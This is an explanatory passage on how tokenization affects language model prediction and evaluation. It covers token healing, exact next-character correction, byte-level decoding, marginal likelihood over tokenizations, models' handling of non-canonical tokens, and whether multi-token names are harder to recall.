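Removing one token isn't always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes "l", but the most probable token that starts with "l" is "l" itself, so the method puts it back and the model writes "Hello, worlwide". Removing " wor" as well would let the model choose " world".

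An exact method adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences whose text begins with the prompt. The last token may extend past the end of the prompt. For a prompt s, the probability that the next character is c is

P(c | s) = P(text begins with s followed by c) / P(text begins with s)

In the toy language, a text that begins with the letter A has either AA or A as its first token, each with a probability of 0.5. Only the token A leads to a B, so the formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 for B, which is correct. For "Hello, worl", there are 36,608 sequences to add up in GPT-2, but the one ending in " world" has 98.2 percent of the total probability, so the next letter is almost certainly "d".

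Summing over every token sequence would take too long for most prompts, so Vieira and colleagues use a form of beam search. Phan and colleagues leave out sequences that the tokenizer would never produce, as do Hayase and colleagues. In the method of Hayase and colleagues, the remaining sequences differ only near the end of the prompt, so the model has to process only 0.72 extra tokens on average to make the correction.

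Hayase and colleagues compared their method with ordinary prompting and with several versions of backtracking, which, like token healing, remove one or more tokens. The table shows the error rates.

| Task | Uncorrected (%) | Best backtracking (%) | Exact method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next character, English | 70.5 | 23.7 | 18.4 |
| Next character, Chinese | 67.2 | 50.4 | 47.3 |
| Completing a program | 43.5 | 25.9 | 17.6 |

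The uncorrected error rates are high because the prompts stopped at random points, often in the middle of a word, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would see such errors. Many of the remaining errors are unavoidable, since nobody can always predict the next character. In English, backtracking by removing up to four tokens gave slightly more errors than removing up to two. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the model then often spells the removed text in an unusual way.

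Phan and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial two-letter language with known probabilities. Without correction, some of the model's estimates were far off, including zeros for letters that do occur, while the corrected estimates closely matched the true values. They show this in a chart but don't give an error rate. Vieira and colleagues compared narrow beams with a beam of 128 in four models. With a beam of two, the average distance between the predictions was at most 0.00065, where zero means identical. This shows that a narrow beam approximates a wide one well, but the test didn't compare errors before and after correction. In the copying task of Xu and colleagues, an exact method raised accuracy to 100 percent.

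### Writing an answer one byte at a time

The same calculation can make a token-based model write whole answers byte by byte. If the prompt ends at a safe boundary, sampling from the converted model at a temperature of 1 gives each text almost the same probability as before, so the conversion adds no knowledge. But it can change the result of greedy decoding, which now chooses the most probable byte and so adds together the probabilities of all tokens that start with the same letter.

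In the invented city model, "New" and "NYC" both start with N, and together they are more probable than "Chicago". Greedy decoding over bytes therefore starts with N, chooses "e" over "Y", and produces "New York City".

This correction depends on how the answers happen to be spelled. If the right answer, "Boston", had a probability of 0.40, and "Chicago" and "Cleveland" had 0.30 each, greedy decoding over bytes would start with C and miss the right answer. Hayase and colleagues found almost no difference in the program-completion test, where 82.4 percent of programs were correct with bytes and 82.0 percent with tokens. They didn't make this comparison on factual questions.

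Retraining a model to write bytes can make greedy decoding worse. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model in this way. In one test of an early version on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 34 of 198 replies ran to the length limit without giving an answer, while the original model always gave one. The paper attributes the problem to the model having to make about four choices instead of one, since a token covers about four bytes. Rules that forced the model to finish raised the number of correct answers to at most 120, compared with 170 for the original. However, retraining also changed the model's weights, so the lower score may not be due to the smaller units.

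### What is lost by scoring one token sequence

Researchers usually calculate an answer's probability from its canonical tokenization, the token sequence the tokenizer produces for that text. But the model can produce the same text through other token sequences, so the text's full probability is the sum over all of them. If a model gives a probability of 0.150 to the single token "NYC", 0.002 to the sequence "NY", "C", and 0.0001 to "N", "Y", "C", the canonical score is 0.150 and the full probability is 0.1521.

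Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue that evaluations should use the full sum, also called the marginal probability. An exact sum is usually impractical, so researchers estimate it by sampling. One method, importance sampling, draws K token sequences t from a simpler distribution Q and computes

P(string) ≈ (1/K) Σ P(t) / Q(t)

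The division corrects for how often Q produces each sequence. Cao and Rimell found that the full sum could give English and German models significantly lower perplexity, especially on text unlike their training data.

Later estimates of the loss are mostly small. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that the full sum changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5 percent in most cases, but by more for text with long, complex words. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical sequence is usually the most probable one and has nearly all of the string's probability.

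Vieira and colleagues report a much larger difference. Adding up the probabilities of several token sequences reduced the average number of bits per byte by 16 to 19 percent in four models. They used only the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set, about a page and a half of text, so the passage may be unusual. Hayase and colleagues found that excluding non-canonical next tokens changed the loss of two OLMo2 models by less than 0.03 percent. That test covers only one step after canonical text, so it doesn't fully settle the disagreement.

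A rough calculation shows how these differences would affect short answers. "New York City" had a canonical probability of 0.30 in the invented model. A change of 0.5 percent in the log-probability would raise it to 0.302, and a change of 18 percent would raise it to 0.37. The larger change could affect a close ranking, but it would raise an answer with a probability of one in a billion, such as Gemma's "Volvo Buses", to only about four in 100 million.

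Canonical scoring also can't explain why right answers were missing from Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 samples. Sampled answers are judged by their text, whatever tokens the model used to write them. Canonical scoring can make a researcher underestimate an answer's probability, but it doesn't make the model write that answer less often.

*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) cites earlier work which found that the combined probability of non-canonical sequences can sometimes select better answers to questions than traditional decoding does. In Gekhman and colleagues' terms, this probability would be an external score, but they didn't test it. Including it might shrink the gap they found between the probe and the best external score.

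A larger measurement error occurs when the scored text ends inside a token. In an example from Xu and colleagues, Llama 3.2 assigns " processing" a probability of 0.788 after "natural language", but scoring " processin" by its own tokens gives 0.0000135. The probability of " processin" should be at least 0.788, because any text that continues with " processing" also continues with " processin". The error is in the researcher's calculation and would not affect the model's reply.

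### How well models read unusual tokens

Current models can often understand text that has been split in ways they never saw in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this by replacing the canonical tokens of a prompt with other tokens that spell the same text. Performance fell as the tokenization differed more from the canonical one, but it generally fell less for stronger models.

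Some changes even helped. Splitting text into characters improved results on string manipulation and code understanding by up to 14 percent, and grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic with large numbers by 33 percent. Grouping from the left might split 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, while grouping from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, which lines up thousands with thousands when the model adds two numbers. In these cases, the usual tokenization kept the model from giving answers it could otherwise work out, but the difficulty came from the input.

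Zheng and colleagues also compared base models with post-trained ones. Both understood the unusual sequences but treated them as if they contained misspellings. Base models tended to imitate the supposed mistakes and soon wrote nonsense, while post-trained models kept writing fluently. This helps explain how a model can read "world" correctly as " wor" and "ld" but almost never write "ld" after " wor". The model only has to recognize the word to read it, but writing it that way would require predicting a token sequence that never occurred in training.

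### Are names with more tokens harder to recall?

Splitting a name into more tokens doesn't have to lower its probability. If a name has a probability of 0.30 as one token, a perfectly trained model with a different tokenizer could give its first half a probability of 0.30 and its second half a probability of 1 after the first half. Real models may give the split name a lower probability because they have to learn it as a sequence. They may also give it a higher one, because a rare name's single token can be under-trained while its pieces are common.

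Comparing accuracy for short and long names wouldn't settle the question, because BPE gives single tokens to common strings. Training data also contains more about people with common names, so better recall of those names could have nothing to do with tokenization. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined nearly 500,000 first names from Florida voter records and found that only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12 tokenizers tested. Among the more common names, an increase of one standard deviation in log frequency nearly tripled the odds that at least one tokenizer had a single token for the name.

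A brief search found no study that compares how often models recall names with different numbers of tokens while controlling for the names' frequency in the training data. Early tests of factual recall couldn't make this comparison because, as *X-FACTR* (2020) points out, they included only single-token answers and so left out names such as "United States".

Nayeem and Rafiei come closest to the necessary control. They matched 200 single-token names with names of two or three tokens by frequency in voter records, length and demographic group. They put the names into prompts about topics such as job applications and measured which adjectives a middle layer favored. The two kinds of names gave systematically different results in all eight demographic groups. But the prompts contained the names, so the models didn't have to recall them. Frequency in voter records is also only a rough guide to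 frequency in training data, as the paper acknowledges.

*What's in a Name?* (2020) found no significant difference in BERT's accuracy on one language task between names of one, two, and three or more tokens. Here too, the names were part of the input.

A better test might compare how well models recall names just above and just below the cutoff that determines which strings get their own token. These names should have similar frequencies, so a sharp difference in recall would suggest that tokenization affects it. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) uses this kind of design to estimate the effect of including a string in the vocabulary.

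The number of tokens in a name seems to affect how well models match it across scripts, but it doesn't fully explain their performance. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether models match names in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi, with the same names in Latin letters. On average, Qwen's tokenizer split a Devanagari name into 16.5 tokens, Llama's into 10.1 and Gemma's into 9.3. Names with more tokens were harder to match, but names with similar token counts had different results. Of 159 names with 11 or 12 tokens, the model matched 36 and missed 123. The difference in performance between scripts was also about as large for Llama and Gemma as for Qwen, even though they used far fewer tokens per name.

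Replacing the Devanagari names with automatic Latin transcriptions reduced the number of tokens but usually made performance worse. Replacing them with the Latin spellings people actually use improved performance. Familiarity with a spelling may therefore matter more than how many tokens it takes, though the test involved matching names, not recalling them.

In Chinese, an answer's first token is often a single character. In the texts Hayase and colleagues used, a token covered 1.4 characters on average in Chinese and 4.5 in English. Many answers can share a first character, so later tokens may determine more of the answer. The closest evidence on recall is that Sok and colleagues' cue helped less in non-Latin scripts. But a shorter cue also reveals less, so this doesn't show that models recall facts less well in those scripts.
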